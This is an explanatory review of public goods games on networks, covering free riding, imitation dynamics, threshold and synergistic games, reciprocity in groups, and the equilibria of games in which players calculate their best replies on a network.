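# Cooperation in Public Goods Games on Networks: Group Structure, Punishment and Free Riding

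## The public goods game, free riding and networks

A public goods game models a group whose members all benefit from something they provide jointly, although each would do better to let the others contribute. Each member decides whether to put money or effort into a common pot. The pot is multiplied by a fixed factor and shared equally among all members, including free riders, who put nothing in. Economists run the game with paid volunteers to study how people provide things like street lighting or clean air, and biologists use the same model for organisms that make something their neighbours can use without contributing. In the textbook version, groups form at random. But people and animals mostly interact with the same few others repeatedly, so researchers also draw groups from networks. They want to know whether contributors can survive on networks in conditions where they would die out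 in random groups, and whether punishing free riders helps.

### The game and its payoffs

G players share one pot. A cooperator pays a cost c into it and a defector, or free rider, pays nothing. The multiplication factor r is the number by which the pot grows before the players divide it. If g of the G players cooperate, the pot comes to rgc, and the payoffs, in the form that Wang and Su (2024), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, give them, are

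cooperator: rgc/G − c

defector: rgc/G

This game is linear, meaning that each further contribution adds the same amount to the pot. (Games in which early or late contributions count for more can behave quite differently.)

A defector always earns exactly c more than a cooperator in the same group. But a player deciding whether to contribute gives up less than c by doing so, because their contribution raises g by one and they recover r/G of each unit they pay in, the marginal per capita return. A contribution costs the contributor more than it returns to them when r is below G, and earns the group more than it costs when r is above 1, so the dilemma exists for r between 1 and G.

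Take five players who can each contribute one unit, with r = 3. The marginal per capita return is 0.6.

| Other players who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Defecting earns 0.4 more in every row, so a self-interested player does not need to guess what the others will do. But if all five players reason this way, they each end with nothing, whereas they would have had 2 each if all had contributed. Defecting also harms mostly other people, since one player who defects from a fully cooperative group gains 0.4 while each of the other four loses 0.6.

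Laboratory versions change only the numbers. *Public goods games* (Hauert, 2005) describes a game in which six players hold $10 each and the experimenter triples the pot. Everyone leaves with $30 if all invest everything, but each dollar invested returns only 50 cents to the investor. Real players seldom make the choice that the table shows to be most profitable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry, total contributions typically lie between 40% and 60% of the social optimum, and they decline when the same people play repeatedly, though never to zero.

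### The free-rider problem before the game

Concern about free riding is much older than the public goods game. Cullity, in *The Free Rider Problem*, finds it stated explicitly in Hume's *Treatise* of 1739–40. Hume argues that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, but a thousand cannot, because each will look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. The modern economic theory starts with Paul Samuelson, who in 1954 defined a "collective consumption good" as one that a person can consume without leaving less of it for anybody else. In 1959 Richard Musgrave added a second criterion, that nobody can keep non-payers from enjoying the good, and economists now usually require both.

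Musgrave's criterion is the one that creates free riders, and the equal split of the pot reproduces it exactly. Samuelson's fits the game less well, because if r stays fixed and a sixth player joins without contributing, everyone's share shrinks, whereas an extra ship doesn't reduce the light that other ships get from a lighthouse.

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, disputed the assumption, held by many scholars of politics, that people with a common interest would organise to pursue it because each of them stood to gain. A member of a large group gets the benefit whether or not they help, and their own help makes no noticeable difference, so Olson argued that rational and self-interested members will not act unless someone coerces them or offers a separate private reward. He pointed out that no major state in modern history has supported itself through voluntary dues, despite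 the force of patriotism. He made an exception for small groups, which he expected to provide some of the good voluntarily, though usually too little. The linear game illustrates this exception. With r = 3, the marginal per capita return is 1.5 in a group of two, so there is no dilemma, but it is 0.06 in a group of fifty. The argument depends on r staying constant as the group grows. When experimenters varied group size and marginal return separately, larger groups sometimes contributed more, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports.

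The best-known version of the problem came three years after Olson's. In *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*, an excerpt from his 1968 article in *Science*, Hardin imagines a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps nearly all the proceeds, while all the herdsmen share the harm from overgrazing, so he and everyone else keep adding animals. "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all," he concluded. Here people contribute by holding back, and the resource can be used up, but the incentive is the same as in the table above. Fieldwork has since shown that ruin is not inevitable. Cullity gives a central place to Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990), which documented communities that had managed shared resources under certain conditions without state regulation or private ownership. Members of such communities know and watch particular other members, which a model with random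 groups leaves out.

### Networks

A network consists of nodes, which here stand for players, and links between pairs of them. Two players with a link between them are neighbours, and a player's degree k is the number of neighbours they have. Clustering measures how often a player's neighbours are also neighbours of one another, in other words how many triangles the network contains. A few standard networks recur throughout the literature:

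| Network | Degree | Clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Complete graph of N players (everyone linked to everyone) | N − 1 | 1 |
| Square lattice (a grid) | 4 | 0 |
| Triangular lattice | 6 | 0.4 |
| Star (one hub, n leaves) | n for the hub, 1 for each leaf | 0 |
| Random network (each pair linked with probability p) | p(N − 1) on average | about p |
| Scale-free network | low for most players, very high for a few | depends on how it grew |

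Modellers usually wrap a lattice around at the edges so that no player sits on a border. Scale-free networks are named for their lack of a typical degree. Modellers usually grow them one node at a time, with each new node more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. Wang and Su also use small-world networks. To build one, the modeller arranges players in a ring, links each to the nearest few on either side, and then redirects some of the links at random, which destroys triangles but doesn't change the average degree.

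A network of pairs does not by itself determine which players share a pot. Most models put each player in a group with all their neighbours, and this choice matters a good deal.

### Players who calculate and players who copy

Researchers model two kinds of player. The first knows the rules and picks the action with the highest payoff given what the others are likely to do, called the best reply. If everyone is playing a best reply, nobody has a reason to change, and the group is at a Nash equilibrium. In the linear game with r below G, that equilibrium is universal defection. The second kind of player knows nothing about r or G and tends to copy the strategy of those with higher payoffs. In biology, the same dynamics arise without learning, because organisms that do well leave more offspring of their own type. Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013) introduce the game in *Evolutionary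 dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* with a colony of microbes, some of which release a costly chemical that benefits them all.

Calculating one's own payoff and copying group-mates can lead to different choices even in a single group. Suppose five players have r = 6. A player who calculates will contribute, because each unit contributed returns 1.2 to the contributor. A player who copies group-mates sees that defectors still earn one unit more than cooperators and is drawn towards defecting.

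How exactly do players copy? Two rules dominate. Under pairwise comparison, a randomly chosen player i picks one neighbour j at random and adopts j's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−δ(f_j − f_i))),

where f_i and f_j are the two players' payoffs and δ is the strength of selection. Equal payoffs give a probability of one half. Physicists know this as the Fermi function and tend to write it with a noise parameter K, which plays the part of 1/δ. Under the death-birth rule a random player i dies, or simply gives up their strategy, and the neighbours compete to fill the place with chances proportional to their fitness, exp(δf). Player i's own payoff has no influence. So pairwise comparison sets a player against an immediate neighbour, while death-birth sets i's neighbours against one another, and those are typically two steps apart. The difference sounds like bookkeeping, but Wang and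 Su found that in public goods games clustering notably helps cooperators only under death-birth.

The parameter δ sets how strongly the game's payoffs affect whether one player copies another. Suppose that j earns one unit more than i. Player i then copies j with probability 0.5025 if δ = 0.01 and 0.73 if δ = 1, and is practically certain to copy j if δ = 10. Weak selection is the assumption that δ is close to zero. Wang and Su argue that this is reasonable because many things besides one game affect an individual's success. It also makes the mathematics easier, since payoffs then add only a small correction to pure chance, which mathematicians can calculate exactly.

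Stronger selection can change the outcome qualitatively. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, show this for a two-player game under the death-birth rule on a lattice of 100 by 100 players. At a selection strength of 0.01, payoffs have almost no effect on how the strategies spread, and one strategy soon takes over. At 0.1, cooperators and defectors coexist in shifting patches. An exact result for weak selection is therefore a poor guide to what happens when players respond sharply to payoffs. For general selection strengths, the exact calculation is feasible only on special networks such as the star.

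### Why defectors win in a well-mixed population

A well-mixed population, in which every group is a random sample, provides the baseline for judging what a network does. If x is the share of cooperators in the population, the other G − 1 members of a group include on average (G − 1)x cooperators, whether the player cooperates or defects. A defector's expected payoff is rc(G − 1)x/G. A cooperator's is the same plus rc/G, the return on their own contribution, minus c. The difference is c(r/G − 1), which does not depend on x.

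If strategies spread in proportion to their advantage, the share of cooperators follows the replicator equation,

dx/dt = x(1 − x) · c(r/G − 1).

For r below G, the right-hand side is negative at every mixture of the two types, and cooperators die out however many there were to begin with. In the example with five players and r = 3, the average payoff in the population is 2x, so it is 1 unit when half the players contribute and falls steadily to zero as selection removes the cooperators. Cooperators spread only when r exceeds G. In a finite population the threshold is slightly higher, at G(N − 1)/(N − G), because players cannot be their own group-mates. For groups of five among 400 players, it is 5.05 instead of 5. The complete graph approximates this baseline well in two-player games but can be misleading here. If the whole population contributes to a single pot, every defector earns c more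 than every cooperator, so cooperators cannot spread at any value of r.

The calculation assumes that cooperators and defectors have equally cooperative fellow group members, and a network could change that. If cooperators have on average d more cooperators among their fellow group members than defectors have, they earn more than defectors whenever r(1 + d) is greater than G. With r = 3 and G = 5, d has to exceed two thirds. Copying among neighbours tends to make neighbours alike, which raises d. Whether d rises far enough depends on the network and the copying rule. Even a higher average income across the population does not quite guarantee that cooperators spread, because players copy only those near them.

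### Two measures of success

Researchers who simulate these games mostly report the long-run share of cooperators. They start with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors placed at random, let the players copy one another until the proportions settle, and average the share from then on. Perc and colleagues recommend lattices with 200 to 1,600 players on a side, because a strategy can die out by chance in smaller ones. They also recommend running the simulation for ten thousand to a million rounds, where a round gives each player, on average, one chance to pass on their strategy. The measure suits strong selection, where cooperators and defectors can coexist for a very long time.

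Under weak selection, one strategy soon takes over the whole population, and theorists ask how often it is cooperation. They place a single cooperator at random among N − 1 defectors and calculate the fixation probability, the chance that everyone ends up cooperating. They then compare it with the probability if payoffs had no effect. *A Condition for Cooperation in a Game on Complex Networks* (2010) derives this baseline from the starting density. Cooperators begin as 1/N of the population and chance favours neither strategy, so they take over with probability 1/N. Where some players have more neighbours than others, this probability depends on where the first cooperator appears, but Wang and colleagues note that the average over random starting positions is still 1/N. Evolution favours cooperation if the fixation probability is above 1/N, and the critical multiplication factor r* is the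 value of r at which it crosses 1/N.

Checking such a prediction by simulation takes many runs because the effects are so small. *Cooperation with both synergistic and local interactions can be worse than each alone* (2014) used a million independent runs for each estimate, with 400 players and a selection strength of 0.01. Cooperators would win about 2,500 of those runs by chance alone, give or take 50, so even a million runs can only just reveal an advantage of a few per cent.

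This standard is also modest. In a population of 400, a rise in the fixation probability from 0.0025 to 0.0027 counts as success for cooperation, although a lone cooperator still fails more than 99 times in 100. A simulation in which cooperators hold 40% of a lattice under strong selection instead measures whether they survive alongside defectors. The value of r at which cooperators first survive in such a simulation is a different threshold from the theoretical r*, and the two can have different values even on the same network.

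## What changes when two-player dilemmas become group games

The simplest model of cooperation between two players is the donation game. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the partner a larger benefit b, and a defector does nothing. Two cooperators earn b − c each, and two defectors earn nothing. When a cooperator meets a defector, the defector earns b and the cooperator loses c. Defecting saves c whatever the partner does, yet both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The linear public goods game can be broken down into donation games between pairs of players. Most other group games cannot, and they can have outcomes that no donation game has.

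### Splitting the pot into pairs

Because a contributor recovers rc/G, the effective cost of contributing is c − rc/G, as *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas* (2016) points out, and each of the other G − 1 members receives rc/G. If we spread the effective cost evenly over those members, one contribution amounts to G − 1 donation games, each with

benefit: rc/G

cost: (c − rc/G)/(G − 1)

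With five players, r = 3 and c = 1, a contributor loses 0.4 and each of the four others gains 0.6. This is the same as playing four donation games, losing 0.1 in each to give the other player 0.6. In these games, the benefit exceeds the cost when r is above 1, and the cost is positive when r is below the group size G, so they are dilemmas for the same values of r as the group game.

A player's partners in these donation games are all of their group-mates, who need not be their neighbours on the network. If every player on a square lattice forms a group with their four neighbours, each player belongs to five groups and has twelve group-mates, eight of whom are two steps away. Results for donation games between neighbours on a lattice therefore don't apply directly to public goods games on the same lattice.

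The reduction also requires that each additional cooperator in the group change a player's payoff by the same amount. Peña, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*, give the volunteer's dilemma as a game that does not meet this requirement, because a second volunteer adds nothing once one has provided the good. For such games, let j be the number of cooperators among the other G − 1 members.

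| Game | Payoff to a cooperator | Payoff to a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Linear public goods game | rc(j + 1)/G − c | rcj/G |
| Volunteer's dilemma | b − c | b if j ≥ 1, otherwise 0 |
| Snowdrift game for G players | b − c/(j + 1) | b if j ≥ 1, otherwise 0 |
| Threshold game (at least M contributors) | rc(j + 1)/G − c if j + 1 ≥ M, otherwise −c | rcj/G if j ≥ M, otherwise 0 |

Let A(x) be the expected payoff of cooperating minus that of defecting in a large well-mixed population where a share x cooperates. Cooperators spread when A(x) is positive. With two players, A(x) is a straight line, so it crosses zero at most once between x = 0 and x = 1. Hauert, Michor and colleagues (2006) note in *Synergy and Discounting of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* that with G players it can cross up to G − 1 times. Each crossing is an equilibrium at which both types earn the same. Venkateswaran and Gokhale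 (2019), in *Evolutionary dynamics of complex multiple games*, use a three-player game with two such equilibria. The share playing the first strategy settles at 13% if it starts below 74%, and rises to 100% if it starts above.

### When one contributor is enough

Volunteering pays only if nobody else in the group does it, which happens with probability (1 − x)^(G−1). The two types earn the same when b(1 − x)^(G−1) = c, and so

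x* = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(G−1)).

This mixture is stable, because extra volunteers make volunteering less worthwhile. If the good is worth twice what it costs to provide, the equilibrium depends on group size as follows:

| Group size | Share who volunteer | Chance that nobody in a group does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% |
| 50 | 1.4% | 49% |

Larger groups go without the good more often, even though they contain more people who could provide it. The average payoff is b − c at every group size.

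The only difference in the snowdrift game is that the cooperators split the work. In the two-player version, a blizzard traps two drivers on opposite sides of a snowdrift. Each would rather sit in the car while the other shovels, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. With b = 2c and groups of five, 26% of players cooperate at equilibrium, and the chance that nobody cooperates falls to 22%.

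Under weak selection, the standard is tougher. Peña and colleagues count cooperation as successful if a lone cooperator is likelier to take over a population of defectors than a lone defector is to take over a population of cooperators. In a large well-mixed population the volunteer's dilemma then requires b to exceed Gc, or 5c for groups of five. Sharing the cost lowers the requirement to c(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/G), which is about 2.28c. A good worth 2c fails on both counts, although cooperators and defectors would coexist in the calculation above. (Regular networks shift these requirements, and not always in the cooperators' favour.)

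### Thresholds and tipping points

Some goods are useless until enough people contribute. In the threshold game above, also known as the N-person stag hunt, contributors lose their money if the group falls short. The name comes from a two-player game in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together. Suppose again that five players can each contribute one unit and r = 3, but the pot now pays out only if at least four contribute.

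| Other players who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Contributing is now the better choice in one case, when exactly three others contribute and the player's own unit decides whether the pot pays out. The advantage of cooperating is

A(x) = −P(at most 2) + 1.4 P(exactly 3) − 0.4 P(all 4),

where each P is the chance that so many of the four other members contribute. For example, P(exactly 3) = 4x³(1 − x). When half the population contributes, A is −0.36, because most groups fail and contributors waste their money. It is +0.23 when 80% contribute and −0.10 when 95% do, since by then most groups would succeed without any particular member.

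A(x) crosses zero when cooperators make up 64% of the population and again at 93%. Cooperators die out if their share starts below 64%, but otherwise it moves to 93%, where about 95% of groups reach the threshold. This makes 64% the tipping point between two stable outcomes. If the pot always paid out, universal defection would be the only stable outcome.

Lowering the threshold to three makes A(x) negative at every x, so cooperators always disappear. A contribution that decides whether the group meets the threshold then secures a smaller pot, and groups more often have more contributors than they need. Raising the threshold to five means every member must contribute, so the tipping point rises to 76%, but a population that passes it ends in full cooperation.

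What happens to the money in failed groups matters just as much. In the threshold game in *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), every player starts with an endowment and loses it if the group falls short, even if they contributed nothing. Contributors to a failed group therefore lose no more than free riders. With the same five players, r = 3 and a threshold of four, there is no tipping point, and cooperation rises to 96% from any starting mixture. The term "threshold game" can therefore refer to a game in which rare cooperators die out or one in which they always spread.

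### Synergy and discounting

Between the linear pot and the all-or-nothing threshold are goods whose value changes gradually with each contribution. Hauert and colleagues give the example of yeast cells that secrete an enzyme to release food from their surroundings. The first cell to do so may save its neighbours from starving, but once they have had enough, more food is useless. Other enzymes work disproportionately well at high concentrations. To cover both cases, Hauert and colleagues let each contribution be worth w times the one before it. In a group with g cooperators, a defector earns

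(rc/G)(1 + w + w² + … + w^(g−1))

and a cooperator earns c less. Benefits are discounted if w is below 1 and synergistic if w is above 1, while w = 1 gives the linear game. (Discounting here has nothing to do with valuing the future less than the present.)

The outcome depends on whether the first and last contributions to a group return at least their cost to the contributor. The first returns r/G of its cost, and the last returns rw^(G−1)/G.

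| First contribution repays its cost | Last contribution repays its cost | Outcome in a well-mixed population |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Defectors take over |
| Yes | No | Cooperators and defectors coexist |
| No | Yes | Either can take over, depending on the starting mixture |
| Yes | Yes | Cooperators take over |

In the two middle cases the equilibrium is at

x* = [1 − (G/r)^(1/(G−1))]/(1 − w).

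For five players and r = 3, cooperators have a chance only if each contribution is worth at least about 14% more than the one before. If each is worth 20% more (w = 1.2), cooperators take over only if they start above 68% of the population. Cooperators would also take over a linear game with r = 6, but with discounting that makes each contribution worth 10% less than the one before, they make up only 45% of the population at equilibrium.

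*Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) takes a closely related approach, in which the multiplication factor changes with the number of contributors, and also recovers group versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. *Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games* (2024) reports that when the nonlinearity is random, making it stronger causes synergy to outweigh discounting and so promotes cooperation. Compounding may explain this. If w is equally likely to be 1.2 or 0.8, the fifth contribution to a group is worth on average 1.24 times the first.

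Using a single parameter w keeps the mathematics simple but limits the model to at most one equilibrium strictly between universal defection and universal cooperation, so it cannot reproduce the threshold game, which has two. Hauert and colleagues obtained more complicated outcomes by adding competition among defectors, which lowers their payoffs when there are many of them. Cooperators could then survive alongside defectors even when benefits were discounted and the first contribution did not repay its cost.

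### Why reciprocity weakens in groups

Players who meet repeatedly can base their contributions on what others did before. In a repeated donation game, tit-for-tat players cooperate in the first round and then copy their partner's last move. If the partner defects, they withhold help in the next round, which harms only the defector.

In a group of five with r = 3, suppose one member defects and a second responds by withholding their own contribution. The second member saves 0.4, and each of the four others loses 0.6, although only one of them defected. Roberts (2013) argues in *When Punishment Pays* that reciprocity breaks down in groups of more than two because players cannot retaliate against a defector without damaging cooperation further. In this respect, even the linear game differs from a set of separate donation games, where the second member could have withheld from the defector alone.

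Reciprocity is also less clearly defined in a group. If two of the other four players contributed last time, should a player reward those two or retaliate against the other two? In 1988, Boyd and Richerson studied players who contribute if a minimum number of others did so in the previous round. If the minimum is low, defectors can benefit from others' contributions indefinitely. If it is high, one defector can end cooperation for everybody, and reciprocators are seldom in a group where it survives. Boyd and Richerson concluded that the conditions for reciprocity to evolve become extremely restrictive as groups grow.

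The strictest version of the rule is easy to work out. Reciprocators contribute in the first round and afterwards only if every other member contributed in the round before, while defectors never contribute. Suppose that a group plays ten rounds on average and that each unit contributed returns 0.6 to every member, whatever the group's size. A reciprocator who meets even one defector loses 0.4 compared with defecting from the start. The rule pays off only in a group made up entirely of reciprocators, which forms with probability x^(G−1). Reciprocators break even when

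x^(G−1) = 0.4/[9(0.6G − 1)].

Reciprocators must make up 22% of the population for pairs, 39% for groups of five, 75% for groups of twenty and 88% for groups of fifty. Each member gains far more from full cooperation in a group of fifty than in a pair, but this does not make up for how unlikely it is that fifty reciprocators will be grouped together by chance.

*Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas* (Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues, 2014) later found that a single player in a repeated group game has more influence than this suggests. The paper extended zero-determinant strategies to groups. A player using one can enforce a fixed linear relation between their own long-run payoff and the others' average payoff, whatever the others do. The simplest is proportional tit-for-tat, in which a player contributes with probability j/(G − 1) if j of the other G − 1 members contributed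 in the last round.

It works because everyone receives the same share of the pot, so payoffs differ only by what people contribute. Over many rounds, a player who contributes as often as the others do on average therefore earns as much as they do on average. This holds in groups of any size. But it guarantees only that the player matches the others' average payoff. That also happens when nobody contributes, and a permanent defector still earns more than a permanent cooperator in the same group.

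Stronger forms of control weaken as groups grow. A lone player can set the average payoff of the others only if the group size G is at most 2r/(r − 1), where r is the multiplication factor. This limit is six when r = 1.5 and three when r = 3. Pan, Hao and colleagues (2015), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game*, likewise found that a player can fix the others' total payoff only if the group is small or the multiplication factor is low. Hilbe and colleagues showed that players can regain this control by forming an alliance that follows a common strategy. In a group of twenty with r = 3, ten allies are enough to set the average payoff of the other ten.

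Hilbe and colleagues also simulated alliances in groups of seven, with r = 3 and outsiders who followed random strategies. Extortionate alliances, which claim a larger share of any gains, did best relative to the outsiders. But once an alliance was large enough, its members earned the most in absolute terms by being generous and accepting a larger share of any losses, because they avoided rounds of mutual retaliation. The researchers assumed the alliance already existed and did not address how one would form, which is itself a problem of cooperation.

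These results describe what a player can enforce, but evolution need not favour players who enforce it. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* (Hilbe, Wu and colleagues, 2015) reports simulations in which generous reciprocity did well in small groups, but larger groups favoured defection. Boyd and Richerson's pessimism about large groups therefore still holds, at least where players cannot coordinate.

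### Two ways to enlarge a group

Whether large groups are worse at cooperating depends on what stays fixed as they grow. Holding r constant means that the members divide the same return among more people, so the marginal per capita return falls. Holding the marginal return constant means that every member gets as much from each contribution as before, so r has to rise in proportion to G. With contributions of one unit, the linear game gives:

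| Held constant | Group size | r | Marginal return | Net cost of contributing | Payoff if all contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| r | 20 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 2 |
| r | 40 | 3 | 0.075 | 0.925 | 2 |
| Marginal return | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Marginal return | 20 | 12 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 11 |
| Marginal return | 40 | 24 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 23 |

Olson's argument requires a constant r, which suits goods that people use up, such as a shared catch of fish, whereas a constant marginal return suits goods like the light from a lighthouse. *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes* compared groups of 4, 20 and 40 people under both conditions to separate their effects.

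In a large well-mixed population, selection in the linear game depends only on the net cost of contributing. Enlarging the groups while holding the multiplication factor r constant makes cooperators die out faster. Enlarging them at a constant marginal return doesn't change how fast cooperators die out, even though the rewards of full cooperation rise from 2 to 23. This is because cooperators and defectors benefit equally from others' contributions. The larger rewards would give players more reason to contribute if they cared about the group's total earnings, but not if they merely copied success.

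This separation fails in nonlinear games. In the volunteer's dilemma, each member's benefit from the good is the same at every group size, yet larger groups go without it more often. Synergy can instead favor cooperation in larger groups. If the first contribution returns 0.6 to each member and each later one returns 1.2 times the one before (w = 1.2), cooperators always lose in groups of two or three. Groups of four have a tipping point at 93% cooperators, which drops to 68% for groups of five and 29% for groups of ten. This improvement requires synergy to keep compounding until the tenth contribution is worth more than five times the first, which few real goods could sustain.

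Group size and marginal return also change together in many network models. If each player forms a group with all their neighbours, raising the degree from four to eight enlarges the group from five to nine. At r = 3, this cuts the marginal return from 0.6 to 0.33, so the lower return, rather than the arrangement of links, may explain a drop in cooperation on the denser network.

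## Who contributes when players calculate their best reply

In the linear game, a player with a marginal return below 1 does best by contributing nothing, whatever network the groups come from. The network affects players who calculate their best reply only if the value of contributing depends on what their neighbours already provide. The standard economic model of this situation is in *Public goods in networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2007). Its players could be farmers testing a new crop, who learn from their own trials and their neighbours', but learn less from the tenth trial than from the first.

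### A good with diminishing returns

Each player chooses how much effort to make, from zero upwards, and receives

b(own effort + neighbours' total effort) − c × own effort.

Here b is a function that always rises but flattens out, and c is the cost of a unit of effort. The players have no pot to divide, so a neighbour's effort is worth as much to a player as their own, however many others also benefit. Let e* be the amount at which one more unit adds exactly as much benefit as it costs, or b′(e*) = c. A player with no neighbours provides e*. A player with neighbours fills the gap:

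best reply = e* − neighbours' total effort, or zero if the neighbours provide e* or more.

Unlike in the linear game, other people's effort replaces one's own, and a player free rides only if somebody nearby is doing the work.

The examples below use b(y) = 2√y and c = 1, so e* = 1. A player who provides 1 unit alone earns 2 − 1 = 1, and a player whose neighbours provide that unit earns 2 without contributing.

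### Providers and free riders

Some equilibria are specialised, meaning that every player provides either e* or nothing. A provider would cut back if any neighbour also provided, so no two providers can be neighbours. Every free rider must have at least one neighbour who provides, because otherwise they would start providing themselves.

An independent set is a set of players with no links among them. It is maximal if every player outside it has a neighbour in it, so nobody else can join without creating a link inside the set. These are the same two conditions required for a specialised equilibrium, so the providers in such an equilibrium always form a maximal independent set, and every maximal independent set gives a specialised equilibrium.

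At least one such equilibrium exists on every network. Goyal (2018), in *Heterogeneity and Networks*, proves this by numbering the players, going through them in order, and adding each one to the set of contributors if they have no link to anyone already in it. On a complete graph, the first player provides for everyone. The order is arbitrary, so people with identical tastes and positions can end up with very different payoffs.

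Equilibria with intermediate efforts also exist. If all players have k neighbours, everyone providing e*/(k + 1) is an equilibrium. Two players with a link between them can split e* in any proportion. On a square lattice, players have at least three ways to reach equilibrium:

| Arrangement on a square lattice | Share who contribute | Average payoff | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chequerboard of providers and free riders | 50% | 2.5 | Yes |
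| Each free rider next to exactly one provider | 20% | 1.8 | No |
| Everyone provides e*/5 | 100% | 1.8 | No |

### Which equilibria are stable

To test whether an equilibrium is stable, economists change every player's effort slightly and let the players adjust gradually towards their best replies. The equilibrium is stable if their efforts return to it.

Bramoullé and Kranton found that an equilibrium with no others arbitrarily close to it is stable only if it is specialised and every free rider has at least two providers as neighbours. If a provider cuts their effort a little, a free rider with two providers still receives more than e* and does nothing, so the provider is left short and goes back to e*. A free rider who depends on one provider makes up the shortfall, so the provider has no reason to go back.

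By this standard, many networks have no stable equilibrium. After a disturbance, two players who share e* settle on a nearby split instead of returning to their original one. Bervoets and Faure (2018), in *Stability in Games with Continua of Equilibria*, therefore treated a continuous range of equilibria as one unit and asked whether players return to the range. At least 99.5% of the 11.7 million connected networks of ten players have such a range. Bervoets and Faure proved that every network has at least one stable equilibrium or stable range, and that one of these always includes an equilibrium with as many providers as the network allows.

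By their test, a specialised equilibrium is unstable if any provider has two free riders who depend on that provider alone and are not linked to each other. When the provider cuts back, both free riders step in, and together they supply more than the provider withdrew. The equilibrium on the lattice with 20% providers is unstable because each provider has four such free riders, none of whom are linked to each other.

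### The star

A star has two maximal independent sets, the hub alone and all the leaves together. It has no equilibrium in which everybody contributes. Each leaf and the hub would have to provide e* between them, but so would the hub and all the leaves, which is impossible with more than one leaf. With four leaves, the payoffs are:

| | Hub provides | Leaves provide |
|---|---|---|
| Hub's payoff | 1 | 4 |
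| Each leaf's payoff | 2 | 1 |
| Total payoff | 9 | 8 |
| Stable? | No | Yes |

If the hub cuts its effort by 0.01, each of the four leaves adds 0.01. The hub now receives 0.04 from them and cuts further, until the leaves make all the effort. Players therefore will not sustain the better outcome, in which the hub contributes.

The ranking of the total payoffs does not depend on the square root. With n leaves, moving the work from the hub to the leaves adds (n − 1)ce* in costs, and the only gain is that the hub benefits from ne* units instead of e*. Each unit beyond e* is worth less than c to the hub, so the gain is always smaller than the added cost. Both equilibria fall far short of the highest possible total payoff, which is 25 and requires the hub to provide 25 units.

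Having fewer providers isn't always better, as the lattice shows. In *Refinement of the Equilibrium of Public Goods Games over Networks*, Pandit and Kulkarni (2016) relate which equilibrium is best to how quickly b flattens beyond e*. If extra effort is still worth nearly its cost, the providers in the best equilibrium have the most neighbours in total, which favours the chequerboard. If extra effort is almost worthless, providers who overlap waste effort, and on networks without cycles the best equilibrium has as few providers as possible. On the lattice, the chequerboard's average payoff would fall from 2.5 to 1.5 if effort beyond e* were worth nothing, putting it below the other two arrangements.

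### How a new link can do harm

Adding a link between a free rider and another provider helps the free rider and leaves everybody's best reply unchanged. Adding a link between two providers changes their best replies, because each can now rely on the other's contribution. Bramoullé and Kranton concluded that total welfare can be higher when some links are missing from a network.

In one example, two players, Ann and Bob, are each linked to the same three others, and there are no other links. Ann and Bob provide 1 unit each, the other three enjoy 2 units for free, and the total payoff is 10.5. This equilibrium is stable. If Ann and Bob become neighbours, they cut back to half a unit each, so everyone has access to 1 unit and the total payoff falls to 9. This outcome is unstable. As soon as Ann or Bob provides slightly less, the other three start to contribute, and their combined effort leads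 Ann and Bob to stop providing anything. The other three end up providing 1 unit each, so the extra link raises total effort from 2 units to 3 but lowers the total payoff from 10.5 to 9.9.

### The lowest eigenvalue and the number of equilibria

When one player contributes more, their neighbours contribute less, the neighbours' neighbours contribute more, and so on through the network. If these knock-on effects die away, the players can settle into only one pattern of contributions. If the effects build up, a small initial difference can decide who contributes and who free rides. In *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014) showed that the lowest eigenvalue of a network measures how strongly it amplifies these effects.

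In their model, a neighbour's effort is an imperfect substitute for a player's own, worth a fraction s as much. With e* set to 1, a player's best reply is 1 − s × (neighbours' total effort), or zero if that is negative. The network's matrix has a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 for every other pair. An eigenvector of this matrix gives each player a number, so that the sum of the neighbours' numbers is λ times the player's own. The multiple λ is the same for every player and is called the eigenvalue.

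Suppose all players contribute and their efforts deviate from equilibrium by a small pattern of this kind. Their best replies then deviate by −sλ times the pattern. When λ is negative, the deviation points the same way as before, and it shrinks only if s|λ| is below 1. The lowest eigenvalue, λ_min, gives the most dangerous pattern, so the condition for a unique equilibrium is

|λ_min| < 1/s.

To prove uniqueness, Bramoullé and colleagues found a function of everyone's efforts that has only one peak under this condition. Each player's best reply maximises this same function, given the others' efforts.

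| Network | λ_min | Condition guarantees one equilibrium for |
|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | −1 | s < 1 |
| Line of four players | −1.62 | s < 0.62 |
| Prism (two triangles, joined corner to corner) | −2 | s < 0.5 |
| Star with four leaves | −2 | s < 0.5 |
| Two sets of three, with all links between the sets | −3 | s < 0.33 |
| Square lattice (even number of players per side) | −4 | s < 0.25 |

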